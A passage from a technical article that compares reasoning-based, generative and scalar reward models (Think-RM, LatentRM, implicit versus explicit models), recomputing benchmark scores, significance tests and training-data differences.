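Mathematics makes up 529 of the 1,327 items and accounts for about three quarters of Think-RM's overall lead. Training the backbone as a scalar model raised its mathematics score by only 2.4 points, while training it as Think-RM raised the score by 15.2. HelpSteer2 is a general dataset, so Think-RM probably learned a habit of checking calculations that carried over to competition problems.

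The habit didn't help much with code, where Think-RM is still close to chance. Perhaps an 8-billion-parameter model can redo a short calculation but can't reliably trace what a program does.

The pattern was the opposite on HelpSteer3, where Think-RM scored 80.3% on code and the scalar model scored 72.9%. Code accounts for all of Think-RM's lead on HelpSteer3, since the two models were level on general prompts and the scalar model was slightly ahead on multilingual and science prompts. A likely reason for the difference is that HelpSteer3's labels record which code answer people preferred, which can depend on the explanation or on following the instructions, while RM-Bench's labels depend on whether the code passes unit tests.

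The first version of the paper claimed state-of-the-art results and an 8% improvement on RM-Bench. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS omits both claims and instead cites gains of more than 10% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, 5% on its Reasoning category and 12% on RM-Bench mathematics. These are percentage-point gains over the short-reasoning models. The gain over the scalar model on RewardBench's Reasoning category is 4.5 points.

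A later version of the paper adds a second backbone. The model card for *Binary-Think-RM-3B* describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the same two stages.

### A lead of two pairs

The in-distribution scores are less precise than they look because the test is small. With 352 pairs, 81.53% is 287 correct, 80.97% is 285 and 75.57% is 266. The other HelpSteer2 scores in the paper also fit 352 pairs, although a few convert to counts that include half a pair, such as 237.5 for the backbone and 263.5 for the imitation-only Think-RM. The halves could come from running each pair in both orders, or from giving half credit when a judge returned no verdict.

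Think-RM's lead over the best short-reasoning model is therefore two pairs. The standard error of a single accuracy p on n independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8153\times0.1847}{352}}\approx0.021$$

or about 2.1 points, nearly four times the lead.

The lead over the scalar model is 21 pairs, or 6.0 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the lead would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But both models judged the same pairs, so a paired test, which looks only at the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, is more suitable. If b is the number that only Think-RM gets right and c the number that only the scalar model gets right, then McNemar's test uses

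$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The published totals tell us that b − c is 21, but not what b and c are. If Think-RM wins 71 pairs and loses 50, z is 21/√121, or 1.91. If it wins 51 and loses 30, z is 21/√81, or 2.33. Two models with unrelated errors would differ on about 119 pairs. Models with the same backbone and training data usually share many errors, so the true number is probably lower and the lead probably passes the test.

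Think-RM's two-pair lead could easily be due to chance, whatever the exact split of wins and losses. Even if Think-RM won two pairs and lost none, a result that one-sided would occur half the time if each pair were decided by a fair coin toss.

HelpSteer3 is larger. Its domain scores are consistent with a total of 1,920 pairs. That is slightly fewer than the roughly 2,024 samples (5% of 40,476) that NVIDIA lists as the validation split, probably because the test leaves out pairs with no overall preference. Think-RM gets 27 more pairs right than the scalar model. This lead under moderate shift could easily be chance, since it would be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 190 pairs, which is unlikely when each gets more than 500 wrong.

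The lead in RM-Bench mathematics is much more reliable. If each of the 529 items counts as one observation, the standard error of the difference is at most about three points, and the lead is more than four times that. The 0.8-point lead in code is well within the noise.

These standard errors cover only the choice of test items. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could also change its score. Hong and colleagues' second set of experiments gives some idea of how stable the results are. They trained all the models on about 4,000 examples to predict how strongly annotators preferred an answer. Think-RM again scored well above the scalar model on RM-Bench, by 72.4% to 66.3%. On HelpSteer2 its lead shrank to 1.7 points, or six pairs, and the short-reasoning model trained on annotators' explanations beat both. Think-RM's advantage on RM-Bench is therefore more dependable than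 its in-distribution advantage.

### Two ways to average RM-Bench

Think-RM's four domain scores on RM-Bench have a plain mean of 71.2, not the published 75.06. The published figure counts every item equally:

$$\frac{129\times66.41+228\times54.68+529\times72.25+441\times91.51}{1327}\approx75.06$$

The same formula reproduces the scalar model's score of 68.27, while the plain mean of its domain scores is 65.7. Both averages are legitimate, and Think-RM leads by 6.8 points when items are weighted equally and by 5.5 when domains are.

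The choice of average matters more when comparing scores across papers. Jiao and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model on the same backbone, at 70.1 on RM-Bench, which seems to put it five points behind Think-RM's 75.06. If 70.1 is a plain mean over the four domains, as RM-Bench averages commonly are, the gap is only 1.1 points when both scores are averaged that way.

The RewardBench results have a smaller discrepancy. The paper gives Think-RM an overall score of 86.35, but its four category scores average 85.96. The scalar model's overall score of 78.07 matches its category average, so Think-RM's lead is closer to 7.9 points than 8.3.

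### What the same data leaves unequal

Hong and colleagues matched the number of training pairs, which not every study does. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), for example, compares its reward models with one trained on more than a million additional samples, and notes the difference. The data budgets in the Think-RM comparison were still unequal.

The scalar model was trained on about 6,000 pairs with one label each. Think-RM was also trained on a judgment of each pair, with its reasoning written out, from a model four times its size. After learning to imitate these judgments, Think-RM produced judgments on HelpSteer2 that averaged about 1,300 tokens. If the larger model's judgments were about as long, Think-RM's training data included roughly eight million tokens of reasoning that the scalar model's did not.

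Think-RM dropped about a tenth of the original training pairs because the teacher, QwQ-32B, never reached the annotators' verdict on them in ten attempts. The scalar model could have trained on those pairs, since it needs only a label. Some of them probably had wrong labels, and removing those helped every model. Others may have been hard pairs that the annotators had labeled correctly.

The comparison could be made fairer by using the same amount of teacher computation to improve the scalar model. QwQ-32B wrote at least 60,000 judgments to produce Think-RM's training set. It could instead have labelled tens of thousands of new pairs for the scalar model to train on, although those labels would reflect QwQ-32B's preferences rather than the annotators'.

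### Do 6,000 examples handicap the scalar model?

Hong and colleagues attribute the scalar model's weak results, even in-distribution, to the small training set. Other results on the same dataset suggest that size isn't the only cause. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs. Their scalar models, trained with versions of the Bradley-Terry loss, scored 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench. A generative model trained to write the annotators' explanations scored 88.1, and one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0.

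A few thousand pairs can therefore be enough to train a good scalar model when the backbone is large. The study also matches the 8-billion-parameter results in that short explanations did worse than the scalar model in RewardBench's Reasoning category, by 13 points at 70 billion parameters and 4.4 at 8 billion. Writing an explanation before the verdict isn't enough to help with reasoning if the explanation doesn't check the answer.

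Better use of the annotations also helps at 8 billion parameters. In the 40-model study by Ahrabian and colleagues, the same Llama backbone scored 83.2 on RewardBench when trained by regression on HelpSteer2's detailed ratings, about five points above Hong and colleagues' scalar Bradley-Terry model and three below Think-RM. The training sets aren't identical, but regression on HelpSteer2 may produce a stronger scalar competitor to Think-RM than the Bradley-Terry model.

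Training on more data helps even more. Skywork's scalar model, trained on this backbone with about 77,000 curated pairs, scored 93.1 on RewardBench, well above Think-RM. Its successor, trained on 26 million pairs, scored above 90 on RM-Bench. The Think-RM result is best understood as a comparison for settings where preference labels are scarce and a strong teacher is available.

Long reasoning can still help on a newer backbone. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a reward model built on Qwen3-8B that can either judge quickly or reason first. On RM-Bench, it scored 80.3 in the fast mode and 88.2 in the slow one, while Skywork's heavily trained scalar model on the same backbone scored 82.6. But the scalar model was one to two points ahead on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

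### Spending the same number of tokens

Think-RM generates much more text per verdict than the short-reasoning models, so Hong and colleagues also gave those models extra computation. They sampled 16 judgments of every pair from each model and took the majority vote.

| RM-Bench | Tokens per pair | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning (annotators), one judgment | 102 | 59.3 | 67.8 |
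| Short reasoning (annotators), 16 votes | 1,535 | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| Short reasoning (QwQ-32B), 16 votes | 6,341 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| Think-RM, one judgment | 1,799 | 72.3 | 75.1 |

The first voting model generated nearly as much text as Think-RM, and the second generated more than three times as much, but both scored at least six points lower. Voting made almost no difference in mathematics.

Voting corrects errors that a model makes in a minority of its attempts, but reinforces errors that it makes in most of them. Suppose a model judges one problem correctly in 60% of its attempts and another in 40%. With 16 votes and ties broken at random, its chance of being right rises to 79% on the first and falls to 21% on the second, so its average accuracy stays at 50%. Longer reasoning can do better because it gives the model a chance to find its mistake within a single attempt.

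A scalar model generates no text and gives the same score every time, so voting can't improve its result. An equal-compute comparison would have to use a larger backbone for the scalar model or combine several separately trained ones. Suppose two answers have 500 tokens each. Excluding the prompt, the scalar model processes about 1,000 tokens, while Think-RM processes the same text and generates another 1,800. On the same backbone, Think-RM therefore needs nearly three times as much arithmetic per pair, and it takes much longer because it generates its tokens one after another.

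### Policies trained with the rewards

Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and using 3,000 prompts from an older collection of conversations. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

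| Reward model used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.5 | 31.1 | 2,296 |
| Scalar | 27.5 | 33.1 | 2,300 |
| Short reasoning (annotators), 4 votes | 31.9 | 40.3 | 2,430 |
| Think-RM | 31.6 | 47.2 | 2,838 |

Both generative reward models produced better policies than the scalar one, but the training procedure changed along with the reward model. The scalar model scored each answer separately, while the generative models compared answers in pairs, and a different method converted those comparisons into rewards. The four-point gain in the length-controlled win rate could come from either the reward model or the training procedure.

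Think-RM's large advantage over short reasoning on RM-Bench did not lead to a better length-controlled win rate. The policy trained with it won more often in the raw comparison, but its answers were 17% longer. Hong and colleagues point out that the two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the conversations used for training, at 65.0% and 64.4%. Long reasoning could help little on prompts like these, and mathematics problems would have tested it better.

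*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a stronger policy, Qwen3-8B. Training against Skywork's second-series scalar model, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B, gave a length-controlled win rate of 68.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and training against another 8-billion-parameter scalar model gave 70.9%. Using Qwen3-8B itself as a prompted judge gave 71.4%. The judge's lead was clearer on the hard prompts of ArenaHard 2, where it gave 32.7%, compared with 26.4% for the Skywork model and 25.4% for the other scalar model. But the judge and the Skywork model had different backbones, so part of that lead may come from Qwen3. Training a scalar reward model from Qwen3-8B and using it on the same policy would help separate the effect of the backbone from the effect of using a prompted judge.

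## LatentRM: a ranking that reverses outside the training distribution

Think-RM was more accurate than its scalar competitor on every test, but Lee and colleagues found mixed results in a matched comparison published in July 2026. Their scalar model beat their generative one in-distribution and did slightly better on PPE Correctness, but it did worse on RM-Bench.

Every model started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and was trained on the same 43,201 examples. UltraFeedback (general instructions) and OpenMathReasoning (mathematics) supplied about 15,120 each, while HelpSteer3 (science and code), WildGuard (safety) and OffsetBias (adversarial pairs) supplied 4,320 each. Each example has a prompt and two to eight ranked answers. None of the models learned from a teacher's written reasoning, so their training data is more evenly matched than in the Think-RM comparison.

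### Four designs

- **The scalar model** reads the prompt with one answer at a time and outputs a score.
- **The generative model** reads the prompt with all the answers. It writes down criteria, discusses each answer and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards it for putting the answers in the right order.
- **The multitask model** has two copies of the backbone, a writer and a scorer. The writer learns in the same way as the generative model. The scorer has a scalar head, reads the writer's evaluation and produces its own score for each answer.
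- **LatentRM** also has a writer and a scorer, but it rewards the writer for text that helps the scorer rank the answers correctly.

All the scalar heads learn from the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends the Bradley-Terry loss from pairs to longer lists. With k answers numbered from best to worst and scores s₁ to s_k, the probability of the correct ranking is

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

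Suppose three answers have scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0. The first has a 74% chance of ranking highest, and the second has a 62% chance of ranking above the third, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.46. The loss is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. With two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

LatentRM uses the same probability to train the writer. Let x be the prompt and its answers, z the written evaluation and y the correct ranking. Training adjusts the writer's weights θ and the scorer's weights φ to maximize

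$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[\ln p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The evaluation z is "latent" because the training data has no correct version of it. The writer produces eight evaluations per prompt, and the reward for each is the log probability that the scorer assigns to the correct ranking given that evaluation.

For example, one evaluation of the coat problem might contain a recalculation of 25% of 50, after which the scorer gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9. Another might contain only praise for the clarity of both answers, which leaves the probability at 0.5. Their rewards are −0.11 and −0.69, with an average of −0.40. Training makes the first evaluation more likely because its reward is 0.29 above the average, and makes the second less likely because its reward is below it.

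The multitask writer's reward depends only on the scores it writes. If it finds the arithmetic error but gives the wrong answer the higher score, it gets no reward for finding the error. LatentRM can reward that evaluation if the evaluation helps the scorer. Lee and colleagues found that when the written scores were in the wrong order, LatentRM's scorer ranked the answers correctly more often than the multitask scorer did.

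### Converting Kendall's tau to accuracy

The in-distribution results are in Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Four answers form six pairs, so a reward model that orders five of them correctly has a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

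The scalar model's tau of 0.673 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and the generative model's 0.588 to about 79%.

The conversion is less reliable when some answers in a list have equal labels. Lee and colleagues trained with tau-b, a version of tau that adjusts for ties. If a list has four solutions labelled right and four labelled wrong, with no further ranking, a reward model that puts every right solution above every wrong one gets a tau-b of only 0.76. If the published results also use tau-b, the converted figures understate accuracy on such lists.

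| Model | ID, tau | ID, approximate accuracy | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 83.7% | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before training | 0.497 | 74.9% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative, trained | 0.588 | 79.4% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 85.3% | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 85.6% | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The scalar model leads the trained generative one by about four points in-distribution but trails it by 5.6 on RM-Bench. This fits the idea that scalar models learn the training distribution closely and generalize poorly, but the PPE Correctness result doesn't, because the scalar model leads there by 1.8 points. The untrained generative model, which is just the backbone with a prompt, beats both on PPE Correctness.

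Out of distribution, training raised the generative model's score by 3.5 points on RM-Bench but lowered it by 3.2 points on PPE Correctness, so a team that used only one of these benchmarks would conclude that training helped or hurt depending on which one it chose.

This disagreement is compatible with the correlation of 0.98 that Malik and colleagues found between the two benchmarks across 17 reward models they trained. All 17 were scalar models, and the few very weak ones among them raised the correlation. Two tests can rank the same scalar model first and still differ on whether a scalar or a generative model is better.

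### Where the two tests disagree

The subsets explain most of the disagreement. The last column shows the trained generative model's lead over the scalar one, in percentage points.

| Subset | Scalar | Generative, before training | Generative, trained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 71.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 | +3.1 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 | +19.8 |
| RM-Bench: code | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 | +1.4 |
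| RM-Bench: safety | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.1 | −1.7 |
| PPE: MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 71.0 | 75.5 | 73.0 | +2.0 |
| PPE: MATH | 76.1 | 89.0 | 85.6 | +9.5 |
| PPE: GPQA (science) | 58.4 | 61.7 | 59.1 | +0.7 |
| PPE: MBPP-Plus (code) | 59.5 | 56.9 | 50.0 | −9.5 |
| PPE: IFEval (instructions) | 64.1 | 53.2 | 52.3 | −11.8 |

The generative model is well ahead in mathematics on both benchmarks. On RM-Bench, mathematics is one of four equally weighted domains and accounts for nearly 90% of the model's overall lead. Across the other three domains, the lead averages less than one point. On PPE Correctness, MATH is one of five subsets, and the model's large deficits on code and instruction following outweigh its lead on MATH.

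Much of the strength in mathematics comes from the backbone, which scored 85.0 and 89.0 on the two mathematics subsets before any reward model training. Training on mathematics problems also made these subsets more familiar, but the scalar model had the same training and still scored far lower.

The generative model's weakness on code and instructions also appears in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, where GPT-4o-mini judged 81% of MATH pairs correctly but only 54% of MBPP-Plus pairs and 56% of IFEval pairs.

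The scalar model's lead on code could come from a mild preference for short answers, so it doesn't show that the model can check programs. The length baseline scores 31% on MBPP-Plus, which means that always preferring the shorter answer would score about 69%. That is higher than all five models here, including the scalar model at 59.5% and LatentRM, the best, at 61.6%.

Even on MATH problems, reinforcement learning raised the generative model's score by 5.9 points in RM-Bench but lowered it by 3.4 points in PPE. The drop is small enough to be due to chance. It could also come from longer lists, since the training lists had at most eight answers and the PPE lists can have ten.

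### One answer at a time, or the whole list

The generative model also had more information than the scalar one. Lee and colleagues merged the five pairs for each PPE prompt into one list and removed duplicates. The generative model received the whole list at once, while the scalar model scored each answer on its own.

Right answers tend to agree, so a model that reads the whole list of solutions could find the right ones by looking for the most common result, without checking any arithmetic. In a list of ten solutions to the coat problem, for example, the five right ones would all end at 37.50 dollars, while the five wrong ones might end at 40, 42.50, 30 and other amounts. The same shortcut could work on multiple-choice questions, but not on code or on instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. The generative model's leads on PPE follow this pattern, although greater skill at mathematics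 would also explain the largest of them.

RM-Bench has three versions of one right answer and three of one wrong answer, so counting how often each answer appears wouldn't help. Seeing several versions together could still make it obvious that they differ only in style. The trained generative model scored 86.2 on Easy, 81.9 on Normal, where the styles match, and 75.9 on Hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The scalar model scored 86.7, 78.7 and 61.6. The generative model leads by 14.3 points on Hard but only 3.2 on Normal.

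Researchers disagree about whether comparing answers directly is better than scoring each one separately. *PaTaRM* (2025) points out that comparing pairs is less practical for longer lists, which the model has to rank through something like a tournament. *RewardAnything* (2025) argues that scoring answers separately misses relative differences between them. But *J1* (2025) found that a judge that scored answers separately did better on PPE Correctness than one that compared pairs, when the pairwise judge had to be right in both orders of the answers.

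In a control, Lee and colleagues gave a scalar head the same context as the generative model, including the full list and the written reasoning. It ranked the training answers much better than the generative model's written scores did. The multitask model's writer has the same reward as the generative model, but using the scorer's scores instead of the written ones also raised PPE accuracy, from 64.0% to 71.9%. Some of the generative model's poor PPE result may therefore come from how it expresses its verdict rather than from its reasoning. However, the scorer is a second 4-billion-parameter network, so the multitask model and LatentRM have twice as many trained weights as the other two models.

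The missing control is a scalar head that reads the whole list without any written reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* comes close to this with a model built on Qwen3-4B that reads both answers and either gives its verdict immediately or reasons first. On RM-Bench mathematics, the model scored 73.1% with immediate verdicts, close to Lee and colleagues' scalar model, and 87.2% with reasoning. Seeing both answers doesn't seem to help much with mathematics unless the model also works through them.

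On style, the immediate verdicts scored 77.4% on Easy, 77.1% on Normal and 78.8% on Hard, without the scalar model's steep decline. Reading the answers together may therefore explain much of the generative model's resistance to style, while reasoning explains its strength in mathematics. This is only suggestive, because the two studies used different training data and slightly different backbones. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored lower with reasoning (58.0%) than with immediate verdicts (63.6%).

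### What the filter did to the in-distribution test

Lee and colleagues started with 80,000 examples, discarded 40% of them, and then set aside a tenth of the rest as the ID test. To choose what to discard, they trained small neural networks on 220 hand-crafted features of each prompt and of each answer. They dropped the examples that these networks predicted best because they thought a reward model could learn superficial patterns from them.

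Because the data was filtered before it was split, the ID test resembles the filtered training data but not the original sources. Filtering could lower the scalar model's ID score by removing examples it would have ranked correctly from surface features, but it could also raise the score by creating new patterns. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the small networks learn only that. Dropping the 40 pairs they predict best leaves 20 in which the longer answer is better and 40 in which the shorter one is. A preference for short answers now gets 67% on both the training data and the ID test, but might not help on any other test.

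The scalar model probably didn't learn this preference, since it did better on RM-Bench when the right answer was the more elaborate one. But it could have learned a less obvious pattern. Testing the same models on a random sample of the discarded examples would show whether the scalar model's in-distribution lead depends on the filter.

The scalar model's lead also varies by subject and is largest on safety, where its tau of 0.929 beats even LatentRM's 0.850. Reinforcement learning made the generative model slightly worse than the untrained backbone on two datasets, lowering tau from 0.592 to 0.586 on UltraFeedback and from 0.506 to 0.470 on HelpSteer3. The scalar model may therefore have done better in-distribution partly because this recipe for training the generative model was weak.

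### One random seed

Lee and colleagues trained each model once, with a random seed of 42, because online reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. The seed affects details such as the order of the training data.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tests. On one of them, COPA, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.83). Seed 42 was no better than the others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which covers a different fine-tuning project, found that scores varied between runs by about twice the usual sampling error.

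The scalar model's 1.8-point lead on PPE Correctness is doubtful even without this extra variation. PPE has 2,555 prompts, and pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so counting each prompt as one observation gives the difference a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. If variation between seeds contributed a standard error twice that size, the combined standard error would be about three points. The 19.8-point gap in RM-Bench mathematics would still be significant even then.

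LatentRM's advantage over the multitask model is also uncertain. It leads by about 0.3 points in-distribution, 1.1 on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. The evidence that a scalar head benefits from written reasoning is much stronger than the evidence that LatentRM's objective is the best way to train that reasoning.

### The comparison with outside models

Lee and colleagues also list published scores for other reward models, including these.

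| Model | Kind | Backbone | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRM | Reasoning with a scalar head | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 82.8 | 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| J1, 8 billion | Generative | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.4 | 52.8 |
| J1, 70 billion | Generative | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 82.7 | 70.2 |
| PaTaRM | Generative | Qwen3-8B | 78.7 | – |
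| CLoud | Reasoning with a scalar head | Gemma-2-27B | – | 62.4 |

The LatentRM paper says these numbers are "not directly comparable" with its own because the backbones and training data differ. It still says that LatentRM matches or beats much larger models, which is true of the models it lists.

But the list leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a plain scalar model of about the same size that Liu and colleagues had published a year earlier. It scored 81.6 on RM-Bench and 74.7 on PPE Correctness, 1.2 points behind LatentRM on one and 2.6 ahead on the other. It was trained on 26 million pairs, about 600 times as many examples as LatentRM, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of data than about the effect of design.

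Copied scores can also contain mistakes. In the list, a 70-billion-parameter model called SteerLM-RM has scores of 72.2 and 63.2, the same scores Liu and colleagues report for another Nvidia model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* lists a 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model at only 52.5 on RM-Bench, so the row probably has the wrong name. The J1 scores on PPE also differ between papers. Liu and colleagues list 59.2 and 72.9 for the two sizes. The papers may differ because J1 has both an ordinary accuracy and a stricter one that requires the right verdict in both orders.

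### Training a policy with each reward model

Lee and colleagues then used each reward model to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a policy for 100 steps. They took 200 prompts from each of the five ID test sets and had another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, compare the policies' answers. The win rates below are for the policy trained with LatentRM and are corrected for answer length.

| Opponent | LatentRM policy's win rate |
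|---|---|
| Starting policy | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Policy trained with the generative model | 51.5% |
| Policy trained with the multitask model | 52.0% |

With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. LatentRM's policy clearly beat the starting policy and the one trained with the scalar model, but its leads over the other two trained policies could be due to chance. Its answers were the shortest of the four trained policies, averaging 1,289 tokens, so length doesn't explain its wins.

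The policy trained with the scalar model did 1.6 points worse against LatentRM's policy than the starting policy did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which a policy learns to exploit a reward model's errors. The difference is too small to show that training with the scalar model did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The generative model's policy came much closer to matching LatentRM's, even though the generative model had ranked answers from these test sets less accurately than the scalar model had.

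## Implicit and explicit reward models: the same network read out in two ways

The designs that Lee and colleagues compared still differed in how many answers they read at once and how many networks they used. A comparison of implicit and scalar reward models can hold much more constant. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025; ICLR 2026), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained implicit models and scalar ones, which they call "explicit", from the same checkpoints, on the same preference pairs, and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, learning rate and number of passes. The models differed only in how the reward was read from the network.

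### Two formulas

Most of a language model's network turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. The last layer is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by this table gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the logits determine each token's probability.

An explicit reward model replaces the table with a single list of weights, u, and uses it once, after the last token of the answer:

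$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Here h is the hidden state after the prompt x and the answer y, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An implicit reward model keeps the table, and its log ratio is a sum with one term for every token:

$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_{k}\ln\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

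where y_k is the k-th token and y_{<k} the tokens before it. In the coat answer that ends "so it falls to 37.50", the implicit reward includes terms for "so", "it" and "falls", although none of these words affects whether the arithmetic is right.

### The puzzle

Lin and colleagues had already found that implicit and explicit reward models differ mainly on unfamiliar data. They trained both kinds using three backbones (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the in-distribution comparisons and over 90% of the out-of-distribution ones.

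Averaged over the nine combinations of backbone and dataset, the implicit and explicit models' in-distribution scores differ by less than 0.1 points. Out of distribution, the explicit model scores higher in all nine, by 1.0 to 4.9 points.

That comparison was slightly less well matched, because the explicit models trained for one pass over the data and the implicit ones for two, at a fifth of the learning rate. These settings had worked best for each type on one dataset, but the differences could have contributed to the gap. Razin and colleagues, who include Yong Lin from the earlier study, removed these differences and looked for a cause of the gap.

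### What one training update does

They first worked out how training on one pair changes the reward of an answer the model has not seen. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the hidden states stay fixed and training changes only u or the table.

For an explicit model, an update on a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ adds a multiple of the difference between their hidden states to u. The reward of a new answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ therefore changes by

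$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}=\eta\,g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The reward rises if the new answer's hidden state is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. The exact words matter only through their effect on the hidden state, and hidden states tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

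For an implicit model, the change compares every position in the new answer with every position in the training answers:

$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y^+)\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y^-)\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\rangle\Big]$$

The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves. For a training answer v, it is

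$$\rho_{kl}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_w\pi(w\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(w\mid x,v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and w in the last term runs over the whole vocabulary. When the tokens match, ρ is positive, and a similar context raises the new answer's reward, much as in the explicit model. When they differ, ρ can be negative, so a similar context can lower the reward of an answer that resembles the chosen one. This is most likely when each token would have been probable in the other's place, as with synonyms.

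### A right answer and its paraphrase

Suppose a prompt asks how the coat's final price compares with its starting price. The chosen answer is "lower" and the rejected one is "equal". Their synonyms, "cheaper" and "identical", never occur in training. Each word is one token, and β and the learning rate are both 1, which makes the step unrealistically large.

In the implicit model, the update raises the logit of "lower" by 0.5, reduces that of "equal" by 0.5 and leaves all the other rows of the table unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to 100%, some of the probability that "lower" gains comes from "cheaper".

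For the explicit model, suppose the hidden states after the four answers are (0.9, 0.1) for "lower", (0.8, 0.2) for "cheaper", (0.2, 0.8) for "identical" and (0.1, 0.9) for "equal". If u starts at zero, the same update moves it to (0.4, −0.4).

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lower" (chosen) | 40% | 55.9% | +0.33 | +0.32 |
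| "equal" (rejected) | 20% | 10.3% | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| "cheaper" (right, unseen) | 10% | 8.5% | −0.17 | +0.24 |
| "identical" (wrong, unseen) | 5% | 4.2% | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Both models now rank the training pair correctly. The explicit model also ranks "cheaper" above "identical". The implicit model gives them the same reward, and its reward for the right paraphrase has fallen.

Razin and colleagues proved that with fixed hidden states and one-token answers, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, no matter how much it is trained. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones in the same way as in training.

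Real answers are less extreme. A paraphrase of a full solution to the coat problem would probably still contain "37.50", so some of what the implicit reward model learned would carry over. Ordinary training also changes the hidden states. The theory therefore predicts which kind of model will have more trouble with new wording, but not how much more.

### A simple test of new wording

Razin and colleagues first tested the theory with 80 training statements and 40 test statements, each paired with a question about whether the language model agrees. Chosen answers expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: never". The researchers trained all the weights of four small backbones, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each.

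Both kinds of model scored 100% on the original answers. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%.

The 2% score is much worse than the 50% in the one-token proof, possibly because of the choice of sentences. Two of the four rejected answers in training began with "My judgement", and both paraphrases of the chosen answer began with "My response". Training made the model less likely to open with "My", which probably lowered the reward of those paraphrases. With only four paraphrased sentences, the test shows that an implicit model can rank paraphrases in the wrong order, but not how often this happens.

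### Results on chat, mathematics and code

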